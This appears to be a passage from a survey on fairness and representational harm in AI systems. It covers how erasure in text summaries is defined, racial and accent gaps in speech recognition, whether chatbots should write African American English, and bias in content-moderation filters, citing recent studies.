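| Alternative | An output that repeats those patterns less | "police officers shot and killed him" |
| De-emphasis | How the output plays down the target | Wording that hides who fired |

A practitioner who dislikes the summary might start by writing a better one and comparing the two. The comparison shows how the original plays down the officers' role. "Died" doesn't imply that anyone killed the person, and "officer-involved" would also fit a shooting in which an officer was the victim. The practitioner then checks whether the article said who fired. If it didn't, the omission wasn't an error, and the "better" summary would contain an invented detail. Finally, the practitioner looks for evidence that the wording repeats an undesirable pattern, and finds research on how news reports obscure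 the police's responsibility for killings. Someone who already knew that research could start there and ask whether a summariser would have learned the habit from news stories.

A system can also cause erasure by introducing an error. Liu and colleagues discuss a report that a white man in a Florida bar had attacked a Black man, Kenneth Hodge, after telling him the bar wasn't for Black people. A summariser described Hodge as white. They count this as erasure because US media often under-report or misreport racist attacks.

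Liu and colleagues did not, however, find erasure in the summary of a story from Edinburgh, in which men posing as police officers targeted foreign tourists and stole money from a Chilean man and two Chinese visitors. The summary mentioned the tourists but left out all the nationalities. Liu and colleagues could say what was missing and write a summary that included it, but they didn't call the omission erasure because they couldn't identify an unjust pattern that it would repeat. They also weren't sure that a summary with the nationalities would be better. This restraint is a strength, because a definition that counted every omission as a harm would be useless.

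In another example, a user asked ChatGPT and Claude to list three female researchers in deep learning, and both included Yoshua Bengio, who is a man. Liu and colleagues use background conditions to judge whom this mistake erased. They argue that it erased the women who should have been on the list, because science has a history of discrimination against women. They found it harder to argue that it erased Bengio's gender, because they knew of no harmful pattern behind it.

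Earlier researchers often left these conditions vague. Liu and colleagues reviewed nine NLP papers on erasure and found that most blamed something like "existing power structures", without always saying who had power over whom. The papers rarely described a better output. One measured how likely a model was to complete phrases such as "I am from" with each country's name, then compared the result with that country's share of the world's English speakers. Liu and colleagues ask why that was the right comparison, rather than, say, each country's share of the model's users.

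### What practitioners need

Exact definitions are useful only if the people who test products can apply them. For *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 of these practitioners between June and August 2024, half of them at large technology companies. The practitioners knew of many published tests, including StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, but no more than two of them had used any one test. Five said they had been unable to use any.

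They all wanted to know first whether a test was valid and specific enough to their product. One had examined a dataset for measuring gender bias in hate-speech detection and found that many samples merely contained words about gender. Another had to write new tests for a workplace system because the published ones resembled casual chat. Half were uneasy about using any public test, since developers might have trained their model on the questions.

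If a test passed those checks, the practitioners wanted results they could understand and act on. One said that "you end up with a number" and then have to ask "when will this number become problematic?" Another's company preferred a short list of about 30 cases that the system must never get wrong. Some put off measuring harms they didn't know how to reduce. This makes sense for a busy team, but a company that works this way will know most about the harms it can already fix. A speaker of a European language with little data considered making a test in that language but dropped the idea because few people would use the test.

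An earlier version of the study, *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024), puts the difficulties specific to representational harms in a separate category. But practitioners told Harvey and colleagues that they had similar trouble measuring other disputed concepts, such as disinformation. The interviews can't show how common any of these problems are. The researchers emailed 73 strangers, only one of whom took part, and people who had struggled with published tests were probably more willing to talk.

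Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* that companies also want tests they can run automatically on each new model. The new definitions should help with validity, because a practitioner can check each item in a test against them. Liu and colleagues' six components should also help with specificity, because each team fills them in for its own product. But Corvi and colleagues leave building and checking tests to others, and Liu and colleagues don't report whether separate teams using their definition would agree. Neither definition includes a threshold for when a result becomes problematic, so somebody still has to decide, for example, whether it is acceptable for a summariser to hide the officers' role in 3% of stories about police killings.

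### Who supplies the moral premise?

Liu and colleagues explicitly call the background conditions the "normative basis" for deciding whether erasure has occurred. They define these conditions as patterns that practitioners judge undesirable, so another practitioner could judge differently.

Suppose the practitioner works for a police union, and the article about the shooting also reports that the man had drawn a gun. The practitioner believes that reporters habitually blame officers before anyone has investigated, and makes that habit the background condition. The target is now the danger the officers faced. The summary "police officers shot and killed him" omits that danger, and a better alternative would be "he died in an officer-involved shooting after drawing a gun". The practitioner has specified all six components, so the sentence that Liu and colleagues offered as the remedy now counts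 as erasure.

They could reply that the union's practitioner needs evidence that reporters do this. That requirement would rule out many invented grievances, but evidence can establish only that a pattern exists. Newspapers in many countries regularly leave out the names of children who commit crimes. This pattern is easy to document, and most people approve of it. A summariser that drops a child's name repeats the pattern, and whether the omission is erasure depends on whether newspapers ought to protect young offenders.

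So exact definitions answer only part of the critics' complaint. They can fix researchers' failure to say what they are measuring. They don't explain why the thing measured is wrong, though they show where that explanation has to go. The union's practitioner and a civil rights group could still use the six components to find out whether they disagree about the facts of the shooting, the effect of the wording, or what the public is owed. They would have much less to discuss if the summary were just called "biased".

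Measures of representational harm are most useful in disputed cases such as police shootings, so their designers can't rely on everyone sharing their premise. A chemist who tests water for lead, by contrast, can assume that everyone wants it removed.

### What a better answer would include

A practitioner could start by giving a reason that people on the other side can assess. In the police example, the reason might be that the public can't hold officers to account if news reports hide what they did. The union may not like this reason, but it can't easily dismiss it. The same concern for accountability supports mentioning the gun, which points towards a summary that neither side proposed: "Police officers shot and killed him after he drew a gun." Blodgett and colleagues gave this kind of reason in 2020, when they argued that filters that penalise AAE continue a long history of treating its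 speakers as inferior.

The people a system depicts could also help write the definition. Johnson and colleagues tried this with image generators. In hour-long online workshops, they showed pictures of familiar objects to eight people from Kerala, nine from Tamil Nadu and ten blind or partially sighted people in the UK. They asked the participants which pictures would be fit to show the public. The researchers turned the answers into checklists. For instance, a picture of a Keralan racing boat should include the standing oarsman who directs the crew.

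Much of this is expert knowledge, which a good reference book might also supply. But the blind participants also said how they wanted to be seen, which an outside expert couldn't have decided for them. They preferred pictures of braille notetakers with braille keyboards, even though some real ones have ordinary keyboards, partly because these pictures suited their campaign for public spending on accessible technology.

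The method has clear limits. Participants disagreed about a third of the pictures, and the researchers left the most disputed criteria out of the checklists. Johnson and colleagues admit that this may reproduce the dominant view within a community. They also held only one round of workshops and made the final decisions themselves, so participants could advise but not veto. When the researchers had GPT-4o apply the checklist to 50 new pictures of the racing boat, it accepted 17% of them, while the researcher who had led the workshops accepted none. A company could adopt a community's standard and still fail to protect anyone because it automated the checking badly.

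Other papers involve communities in different ways. In *Validating and Refining Measurements for Generative AI Evaluation Via Stakeholder Engagement* (Nguyen, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues, 2026), community members checked and revised a definition of erasure. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), a community defines how it wants to appear by choosing and describing real photographs of itself. *Harm is not Universal* (2026), on detecting harmful portrayals of disabled people, has experts draft the guidelines and community members validate them, and identifies who should govern such definitions as an unsolved question.

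Practitioners can keep disagreement among raters in their results. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) cites a study in which men rated the same responses as less toxic than women did, and warns that a majority vote can erase a minority's view. A company could publish separate results for each group of raters, which would at least show whose judgement it followed when choosing a cut-off.

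Preferences can't replace reasons, though. A community has a strong claim to decide how a picture should show its boats, but a much weaker one to decide how a news report should describe its members' violence. The summariser depicts both police officers and the people they shoot, so a company testing it could consult officers and bereaved families. The company could then publish its definition, its reasons for choosing it, the objections it rejected, and the percentage of stories in which the program hid who fired.

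## Design decisions for speech and dialect

Speech recognition errors seem easier to address than stereotyping or erasure, because developers can count the words a system gets wrong. But developers still have to decide whose speech to collect, which errors matter most and what to leave unrecorded. People who agree that a recogniser should work well for everyone can disagree about all of these decisions.

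### Whom a recogniser should understand

Developers usually judge a recogniser by its *word error rate*. They compare its transcript with a correct one and count the words it replaced (substitutions, S), left out (deletions, D) and added (insertions, I). They then divide the total by the number of words in the correct transcript, N:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a patient says, "I need to see the doctor about my left hand," and the recogniser writes, "I need to see a doctor about my hand." It has replaced "the" with "a" and omitted "left", so the word error rate is (1 + 1 + 0) / 10 = 20%. Both errors count equally, although the clinic will care much more about "left" than about "the". If a speaker of African American English (AAE) says, "She happy," and the recogniser writes, "She is happy," the added word gives a rate of 50%, even though the meaning hasn't changed.

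The measure also assumes that each word has one correct spelling. Hutchinson, Rodríguez Louro and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English*, point out that some Indigenous Australians deliberately write "Blak" instead of "Black". If a recogniser outputs the other spelling, the measure counts an error even though the recogniser identified the word correctly. Counting wrong letters instead of wrong words would be too lenient, because the names Kukatj and Kukatja differ by one letter but refer to unrelated language varieties. Hutchinson and colleagues plan to list the spellings that communities accept and count all of them as correct.

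In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested speech recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average error rate in that test was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap was just as large when the speakers said identical phrases, so the problem was mostly pronunciation. In their own 2022 test of four commercial systems, Scott and colleagues found average error rates of 15% for white speakers, 20% for Black speakers, 21% for members of the Yakama, an Indigenous people of Washington State, and 23% for Chicano speakers. These figures are rough because each group had only four people, who read single words inside a set phrase.

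Newer systems make far fewer errors. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine openly available recognisers on about 26,000 recordings of Americans reading from the same set of prompts. Black speakers had the highest error rate on all nine. The most accurate recogniser, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, had an error rate of 8.45% for Black speakers and 2.79% for white speakers. That gap is under 6 percentage points, compared with 16 in 2020, but the rate for Black speakers is three times the rate for white speakers, compared with nearly twice in 2020. The recordings were different, so the figures don't establish a trend. Still, they could be used to support a company's claim that the gap had shrunk or a critic's claim that it had grown. Ginjala and colleagues recommend reporting both each group's error rate and the ratio between groups.

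Choosing the speech recogniser with the smallest gap in error rates between groups can hurt the people this choice is meant to help. On the same recordings, OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3 had an error rate of 10.25% for Black speakers and 9.42% for white speakers, a difference that could be due to chance. A company that wanted the smallest gap would prefer Whisper to Qwen, and its Black customers would get more errors than they would with Qwen. Someone who cares about harm, or about the position of the worst off, should choose Qwen. Someone who objects to inequality itself can still object to Qwen's larger gap, but that is a reason to improve Qwen for Black speakers, not to give everyone a worse product.

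Many recent speech recognisers use a large language model to turn sounds into text. Critics feared that such a model, trained mostly on standard written English, would widen racial gaps in accuracy. Ginjala and colleagues found no sign of this, but they also found that larger models aren't always more accurate. Whisper-large-v3 made more errors with Indian accents than a version one-sixth its size, partly because it invented words. In one case, it transcribed "grow sea monkeys" as "go and see what happens".

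Testing a speech recogniser on prompts read aloud covers the pronunciation of African American English (AAE) but not its grammar. Mojarad and Tang studied both in 10,036 stretches of conversation from 223 African American speakers. Leaving out *is* or *are*, as in *She happy*, raised the error rate of the whole utterance. Simplifying a final consonant cluster, as in *tes'* for *test*, mostly affected the word itself. When speakers did both, the effects added up but didn't make each other worse. Larger or better-trained versions of a recogniser made fewer errors overall, but they didn't consistently reduce the effect of either feature. Mojarad and Tang used older or very small systems, including the smallest English version of Whisper, so the best current recognisers may handle these features better. Their results suggest that developers should look for recordings with particular features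 of AAE and not just collect more hours of it.

Newer systems that answer spoken questions directly are also less accurate with some accents. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) tested two of them with General American speech and with Indian, Spanish and Mandarin accents. OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 answered 93.8% of questions correctly for General American speakers and 88.1% for Mandarin-accented speakers. For Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live, the figures were 94.6% and 89.8%.

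An improvement for one group can also disappear in the next model. Metzger and colleagues found that the error rate for one set of recordings, of speakers with accents influenced by the Ugandan language Nkore, rose by 65 percentage points between a version of Whisper and Meta's next large recogniser. Developers use benchmarks partly to check that a new model hasn't become worse, but only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the developers' own reports considered accent diversity at all. The evaluations always included mainstream US English, so a developer would notice a similar rise in errors for that dialect before releasing the model.

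### What the frameworks add to "close the gap"

Research on African American English and speech technology has concentrated on measuring and reducing errors. *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (Cunningham, Adjagbodjou and colleagues, 2025) reviews 44 papers: 31 from machine learning and NLP, 11 from human–computer interaction and two from linguistics. No community defined fairness or led an audit in any of the 31 technical papers. Some of the 44 are about hate-speech filters and other software for text, so the body of research on speech is even smaller than the total suggests.

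The harms-based approach can make the goal more precise. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, found that recognition errors left African American users feeling "othered", which no error rate would show. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition*, which Jay Cunningham also led, addresses this concern with an audit for three harms. *Misrecognition* is a wrong transcript or no transcript at all. *Misalignment* occurs when the words are right but the system misunderstands them, for example by taking a Twi expression of praise literally, as an insult. *Mistrust* is people's loss of confidence in the system, which auditors would measure by asking them and by tracking how often they correct it or give up.

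In the audit, developers first describe the setting and its risks. They then build a test set that includes idioms, indirect requests and switches between languages. Fluent speakers label the failures, settle disagreements with written reasons and help decide what to repair. The three harms can make one another worse. For example, people who give up on a recogniser stop correcting it, so its developers get less of the speech they need to improve it. The audit is still a proposal, and nobody has shown that different panels of speakers would sort the same failures in the same way.

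Someone who starts from injustice would ask why AAE speakers were missing from the data. Markl and McNulty point out that companies train recognisers partly on recordings from their own customers. Even an accurate sample of customers would underrepresent poorer people, who are less likely to own the necessary devices or have broadband. Markl and McNulty suggest treating speech data as public infrastructure, designed with the communities that speak the language and not only for a market. A government could then pay for recordings of speakers whom no company expects to profit from, much as it pays for a rural road. This would also give small developers the data to compete, but public money alone wouldn't give speakers any say over how companies use their recordings.

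The capability approach would have developers test what people can do by voice. A speech recogniser might get 8% of words wrong for each of two people. One is at a desk and fixes the errors with a keyboard in a few seconds. The other has very poor eyesight, dictates because typing is difficult, and can't easily check the result. Sending a message is harder for the second person, even though the error rate is the same. A developer could ask each of them to dictate a message in their ordinary speech, then record how long it took and whether they had to change how they talked. The easiest improvement for the second person might be a better way to hear and correct the text, which an engineer trying only to close the gap in error rates would have no reason to build.

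Supporters of community authority would ask who owns the recordings and who can stop the project. Cunningham and colleagues propose that communities take part at six stages, starting with the definition of the problem and ending with checks after release. They cite Project Elevating Black Voices, in which historically Black universities keep control of the speech data. AAE speakers have no council, and the universities can fill that role. They are an imperfect substitute, since AAE speakers didn't elect them and many have never attended one. But a university can refuse a company's request and hold the company to a contract, which thousands of separate volunteers can't easily do.

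### Whether a chatbot should write African American English

A speech recogniser only has to process what users say, but designers of a chatbot must also decide which dialect it replies in. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) asked 104 Black Americans what they would want in seven situations, including customer service, email and online lessons. The options were mainstream English, African American English (AAE), automatic matching of the user's variety, a manual switch, or no preference. Overall, respondents favoured mainstream English or the switch. They leaned towards mainstream English in email and were more open to automatic matching in text messages. Sandoval and colleagues conclude that Black Americans want at least the option of AAE.

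Another 228 Black Americans judged how well language models write AAE. They read the start of an interview passage or a tweet, followed by a continuation by either the original speaker or a model, without knowing which. The models were GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 and Mixtral, all now more than two years old. Annotators rated statements about each continuation from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings for passages from interviews with AAE speakers.

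| Who produced the continuation | It contains features of AAE | It sounds like something a Black American would say | It sounds like someone mocking AAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original speaker | 0.18 | 0.39 | −0.88 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.18 | 1.01 | −0.57 |
| Llama 3 | 0.86 | 0.85 | −0.46 |
| Mixtral | 0.72 | 0.85 | −0.74 |

Annotators thought that GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 used more AAE than the real speakers did, and these differences were statistically significant, unlike those in the last column. Sandoval and colleagues had expected the models to do badly and describe the results as encouraging, but they acknowledge that some AAE speakers might find the models' language excessive.

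Spelling may partly explain why the people seemed to use less AAE than the models. The interviews come from the same collection that Mojarad and Tang used, and they explain that its transcribers kept to near-standard spelling, so *tes'* appears as "test". The models could write "gon'" and "lookin'". Annotators may therefore have been comparing transcripts that left out the speakers' accents with model text that spelled an accent out. The original tweets were an even weaker standard of comparison, because annotators tended to disagree that they contained AAE at all (−0.57).

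Average ratings also hide the worst cases. In one continuation, Mixtral wrote "real hard fo' me tuh concentrate, ya feel me?", and an annotator strongly agreed that the passage sounded like mockery. When Llama 3 continued tweets, its average rating for mockery was slightly positive (0.14), compared with −0.79 for the original writers. A company with millions of users would produce a lot of insulting text even if only one reply in a hundred was insulting. Without real examples of AAE to follow, the models failed to follow the instructions, refused to answer or wrote something that didn't fit the conversation.

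Other research is less favourable. Smith and colleagues note that speakers of several stigmatised varieties have found ChatGPT's imitations demeaning. This may be compatible with Sandoval and colleagues' findings, since they gave the models real African American English to copy, which most users won't do. Their annotators were also mostly judging whether a model could continue a Black speaker's words, not whether they wanted a machine to talk to them that way.

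Keeping chatbots to mainstream English doesn't avoid the problem either. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) concerns another fault, which is that models change a user's dialect without saying so. If someone asks a chatbot to shorten a text to a cousin and it also "fixes" the grammar, the cousin receives a message that doesn't sound like the sender. Customers may not mind a bank's chatbot using mainstream English, but here the software has changed the user's own words.

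A designer who wants to avoid harm would probably choose mainstream English for the chatbot's replies, leave users' grammar alone and test thoroughly for mocking output before offering AAE. The survey gives some support to this cautious default. Someone who focuses on injustice would be more suspicious of the survey, because people who have lost jobs or marks over AAE have good reason to avoid it in a professional email, whatever they would choose in a fairer society. A company still shouldn't overrule them, but it also shouldn't cite their answers as proof that mainstream English is the natural language for business.

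The capability approach supports the manual switch, because it gives people an option without requiring them to use it. But a switch that is buried in a settings menu or produces a caricature doesn't give AAE speakers a real option. Automatic matching seems more convenient but carries an extra risk, because the software must first classify the user's dialect. Sandoval and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Valentin Hofmann and others, which found that dialect influenced language models' judgements about people's employability and criminality. A company that stored the classification to choose a tone of voice could later use it in loan decisions, perhaps unintentionally.

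Even a well-designed AAE setting can be misused, because anyone can turn it on. Hutchinson and colleagues raise a similar concern about voice assistants that "sound Indigenous", which might present non-Indigenous customers with an Indigenous servant. A company can't limit an AAE setting to Black users without asking for their race or guessing it, and either would be worse than the original problem. AAE speakers may reasonably disagree about whether the setting is worth the misuse. On the community-authority view, a company should ask them before releasing the setting and be willing to drop the idea. A survey of 104 people recruited online, most of whom had been to college, is a useful start but doesn't amount to the community's permission.

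### What a system should not hear

A community may prefer that a system not recognise or record certain speech, because of cultural rules, privacy or resistance to surveillance. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* calls this *productive non-recognition* and argues that "true competence includes knowing when not to listen". The paper gives no detailed case of a community that has asked for this, but a project on Aboriginal English illustrates part of what it might involve.

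About 80% of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people speak Aboriginal English, which grew out of forced contact with British colonists and combines features of English and Aboriginal languages. A speaker might say "My niece, she did it", or use the Nyungar word *dardy* for something good. Other Australians often mistake Aboriginal English for bad English. Hutchinson and colleagues describe a partnership between Google and the University of Western Australia to build a speech recogniser that works for its speakers.

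Hutchinson and colleagues argue that Indigenous people should get support for whichever of their language varieties they prefer, including those that arose through colonisation. They also argue that developers need culturally appropriate ways of working as well as appropriate products, and should care as much about the varieties people use today as about ancestral languages. They then list eight opportunities and nine risks, about half of which come from the project itself rather than the finished speech recogniser.

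| | Opportunities | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| Using the recogniser | Better dictation; better transcripts of personal messages; better captions; easier use of voice assistants and call centres | A tool that nobody wants; data that misses regional variation; errors that hurt people's self-esteem; forcing Aboriginal speech into the spellings of a colonial dictionary |
| Running the project | Greater understanding of Indigenous history among other Australians; paid work; new skills; more self-determination | Damaged relationships; too little partnership; unsafe ways of recording people; disregard for Indigenous control of data; no credit for Indigenous expertise |

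The researchers had to decide what material to exclude from the speech recogniser's training data. Celeste Rodríguez Louro and Glenys Collard, who is Nyungar, had earlier recorded *yarning*, an Indigenous form of conversation and storytelling. People told them about dispossession, trauma and deaths by suicide. Those recordings remain closed to outsiders. For Google's project, Rodríguez Louro and Collard recommended prompts and picture stories on general topics. An Indigenous-owned company designed these materials. Collard leads a team of Indigenous research assistants who are to check every recording and erase culturally unsafe material before anyone shares the data.

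Leaving out the yarning recordings makes the data less natural, because people speak more naturally when telling a story to friends than when answering a prompt. The recogniser may therefore do worse with the kind of speech that matters most to its users. A developer who looked only at error rates would include the recordings. Hutchinson and colleagues accept less natural data to protect the speakers, which seems right, since the speakers didn't tell those stories to improve a product.

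Community control of the project is limited. Google paid for it and set its goal, and Hutchinson and colleagues acknowledge that this kept Indigenous people from fully controlling its purpose. An Indigenous committee advises on the work. The contract only requires Google and the university to "work collaboratively" to agree how far Australia's protocols on Indigenous cultural property should apply. The researchers expect to make the recordings openly available, subject to the committee's advice, whereas Te Hiku Media licenses its Māori speech tools on its own terms. An open collection would help small developers, but it would be hard to withdraw if the community changed its mind.

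Obtaining consent also takes care. According to Hutchinson and colleagues, Indigenous people often find direct questions awkward or offensive, and some have said yes to non-Indigenous people without fully understanding the question. A developer who asks "Do you agree to this?" and records the answer may not learn whether the person really agrees. It would be better to discuss with speakers what could happen to the recordings, preferably with an Indigenous researcher involved, and to make it easy to withdraw later.

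Leaving sensitive stories out of the training data protects the people who might have told them, but the finished recogniser can still transcribe such stories because they consist mostly of ordinary words. A list of forbidden words wouldn't work well either, because the software would have to recognise a word to block it, and the company would hold a list of what the community wants to keep private. Simpler measures are more promising, such as having the device listen only while someone holds down a button, process speech without sending it to the company, and delete the recording afterwards.

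These measures protect the device's user, but not other people whose speech it can pick up. Hutchinson and colleagues count better voicemail transcripts among the opportunities, but observe that people who leave a voicemail often don't know that software is transcribing it. An elder who speaks at a meeting has no control over a colleague's phone. For this reason, *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* recommends that communities help set the rules on when a system listens, what it stores, and when nobody should use it at all.

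Companies could use "non-recognition" as an excuse for ignoring a language's speakers. A recogniser that doesn't support Wolof behaves the same way whether Wolof speakers rejected it or the company never considered them. But if the speakers rejected it, they made the decision and can reverse it. A company that claims to be respecting a community's wishes should be able to say whom it asked, when, and what they said.

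Non-recognition should also be limited to specific uses where possible. A community might want no recording of a ceremony but still want an emergency line to understand its language. A capabilities theorist would try to protect both, since people need to be able to speak without a machine listening and to get help when they call for it. Someone concerned with injustice would pay most attention to who is listening. AAE speakers might welcome a recogniser that works on their own phones but object to the same software in a prison's phone system, where the people it monitors can't refuse and an accurate transcript could be used against them.

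### How the recommendations compare

The frameworks lead to fairly similar speech recognisers, since almost everyone wants fewer errors for AAE speakers. They differ more about how to test a recogniser and who should control the recordings, and most about what a system should not recognise, because only some of them would lead a company to give up a product that works. In the table, "documented" means a source discussed in this section recommends something close to the entry, though not always in the framework's name. "Inferred" means the entry follows from the framework's reasoning.

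| Decision | Harms | Injustice | Capabilities | Community authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom a recogniser should understand | Report each group's errors, and check for misunderstanding and mistrust (documented) | Treat speech data as public infrastructure, and design it with speakers (documented) | Test whether people can complete tasks in their ordinary speech, and with how much effort (inferred) | Let speakers lead audits and control their recordings (documented) |
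| Whether a chatbot should write a user's dialect | Add safeguards against mocking or offensive text (documented) | Don't treat mainstream English as neutral, or correct users' AAE unasked (inferred) | Offer a switch that is easy to find and works well in both varieties (inferred; Sandoval and colleagues recommend a switch for the sake of autonomy) | Ask AAE speakers before release, and accept a refusal (inferred) |
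| What a system should not hear | Limit listening and storage where the risks are unacceptable (documented) | Refuse to supply tools for monitoring people who can't object, however accurate the tools are (inferred) | Let people stop the listening without losing the service (inferred) | Let communities decide what nobody may record or recognise (documented) |

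## Design decisions for moderation, disability and signed languages

Hardly anyone loses when a speech recogniser makes fewer errors with African American English (AAE). Content filters are harder to improve, because a company that adjusts one to delete fewer harmless posts may also let through more abuse, including abuse of the people whose posts it wanted to protect. Designers of technology for disabled and Deaf people face another difficulty, because some of the people they hope to help don't share their goal.

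### Who decides what counts as offensive

Early research on moderation and AAE traced much of the bias to the people who label the training examples. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two widely used collections of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets. Crowdworkers had sorted the tweets into categories such as "offensive", "abusive" and "hateful", and they objected more often to tweets with vocabulary typical of AAE. Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on the smaller collection. Among tweets that crowdworkers had not marked as offensive, the classifier marked 46.3% of those in AAE as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in English associated with white writers.

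Checking only overall accuracy would have missed this. The classifier matched the crowdworkers' labels for 94.3% of AAE tweets and 87.5% of white-associated ones. It did so well on AAE because crowdworkers had marked most of the AAE tweets in that collection as offensive, so a classifier that called nearly all of them offensive would usually match. A classifier trained on the larger collection also erred in white writers' favour. It classed as harmless 30.5% of the white-associated tweets that crowdworkers had marked as spam, abusive or hateful, compared with 4.2% of the AAE ones.

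Sap and colleagues next tried changing the annotators' instructions. They asked separate groups of crowdworkers whether each of 1,351 tweets could offend anyone. With no extra information, 42.5% of the answers about AAE tweets were "yes". The share fell to 33.1% when the instructions included the tweet's likely dialect, and to 30.1% when the researchers asked annotators to consider the writer's likely race.

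The result supports correcting the labels before adjusting the filter. Reducing harm is one reason to do this, since fewer wrong labels should lead to fewer wrong deletions. The idea of structural injustice better explains how the labels went wrong, since annotators can mislabel AAE without ill will.

The benefit of the new instructions is less clear. About three-quarters of the annotators were white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. Some of the tweets were probably abusive, and a count of objections doesn't show which objections were right. Sap and colleagues didn't train a new filter on the revised labels or study one in use. Hiring annotators who speak AAE would be a more direct remedy, because they would know that "I saw his ass yesterday" can simply mean "I saw him yesterday". Perspective, a moderation tool from Google's parent company, gave the first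 sentence a toxicity score of 95% and the second 6%.

### Thresholds and written policies

Perspective will close on 31 December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, but other filters have the same fault. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested a widely used filter, toxic-bert, on 10,000 tweets in AAE and 10,000 in standard American English. The average toxicity score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.28 for AAE and 0.15 for standard English.

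Choosing the score at which a platform acts on a post is a decision about whose posts to delete, though a manager may think of it as a neutral setting. Ghimire built a demonstration with a slider to show the effect of this choice. A sentence about a "Christian guy" pointing a gun at a woman scores 0.68, and the same sentence about a "Muslim guy" scores 0.90, so a platform with a threshold of 0.70 flags only the second. Ghimire also ran the filter on 20,000 tweets, and at nearly every threshold it flagged more of the tweets in African American English (AAE). The test assumed that all the tweets were harmless, which can't be quite right, and covered only one older model.

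Many newer filters are large language models, and some apply a policy written in ordinary words. A company might try to fix such a filter by adding a sentence to the policy. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested this approach on reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves with pride or affection. They tested four general-purpose models and four moderation systems on 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had already judged each use reclaimed or derogatory.

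The systems' agreement with the majority of these judges ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They did worst with the n-word, where nearly all scores were below zero. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use, though its developers had designed it mainly to check conversations with chatbots.

Chance and Chang added a sentence to the policy for ShieldGemma, a Google filter, saying that reclaimed language was not a violation. The filter's average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. It flagged fewer reclaimed uses, but it was no better at telling the two apart and was more likely to miss real abuse, much as if the threshold for flagging had been raised. WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 didn't let users add such a sentence, so a platform that uses either one can't correct this fault by rewriting the policy.

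The models in this test included GPT-4o and Llama 3, and newer ones may do better. The community's judges also had an advantage, because the researchers had asked them to assume that each writer belonged to the group. A platform usually can't know this without collecting information about its users' race or sexuality, which would create a new risk for them. Still, Chance and Chang used a better standard than the opinions of general crowdworkers. Community authority supports this choice, since people who have reclaimed a word have a strong claim to say when it is an insult.

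### Silenced and unprotected by the same filter

An invented example shows why changing the threshold may not help. A filter gives a score of 0.8 to a Black user's friendly greeting that contains a reclaimed slur, and 0.2 to a polite message telling Black users that they would be happier on another site. If the platform deletes everything above 0.7, it removes the greeting and leaves the abuse. Raising the threshold to 0.9 saves the greeting but still leaves the abuse. Lowering it to 0.1 removes both messages and many harmless posts. No threshold can separate the two messages correctly because the filter has ranked them in the wrong order.

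In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) argue that both errors occur because filters judge a message by its wording instead of by what it does. Labels can contribute to both errors too. The paper cites a 2022 study which found that annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to call AAE toxic and less likely to object to anti-Black language. A filter trained on those annotators' labels would learn to delete Black users' posts and leave up abuse of Black users.

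They tested five openly available systems for both errors in 11 languages. One system was a list of offensive words, one was a toxicity classifier, and three were language models trained to detect unsafe text. Some test sentences looked hateful but were harmless, such as a post quoting an insult to object to it. Others were hateful but contained no slurs or swearing. The table gives results for two of the larger models.

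| Language | Qwen3Guard-8B: harmless posts flagged | Qwen3Guard-8B: hateful posts missed | PolyGuard: harmless posts flagged | PolyGuard: hateful posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

PolyGuard flagged more harmless posts in Arabic than in any other language, and it missed more hateful posts in Arabic than in any language except Hindi. Both models missed more hateful posts in Hindi than in any other language, but a company that counted only wrongly flagged posts would conclude that they treated Hindi speakers best.

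Sabadin and colleagues also compared the systems with individual native speakers who had labelled the same sentences. In 51 of 55 combinations of system and language, the system was reliably worse than the speakers at separating hateful posts from harmless ones. Qwen3Guard-8B did much better than a smaller version of the same model in nine languages but hardly better in Arabic and Hindi, whose users were the worst served. Someone who judges fairness by the position of the worst off would therefore see little progress, even though the average improved.

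The test sentences were artificial, and the three language models were designed to check requests to chatbots, so the figures may not match results on a social media site. Comparisons between many languages can also mislead. If a filter had a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages, and researchers tested 100 posts per language, chance alone would produce an average gap of 9.2 percentage points between the best and worst results. Sabadin and colleagues recommend testing about 200 posts per language to detect a language in which a filter performs 10 percentage points worse than in the others.

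### Judging what a message does

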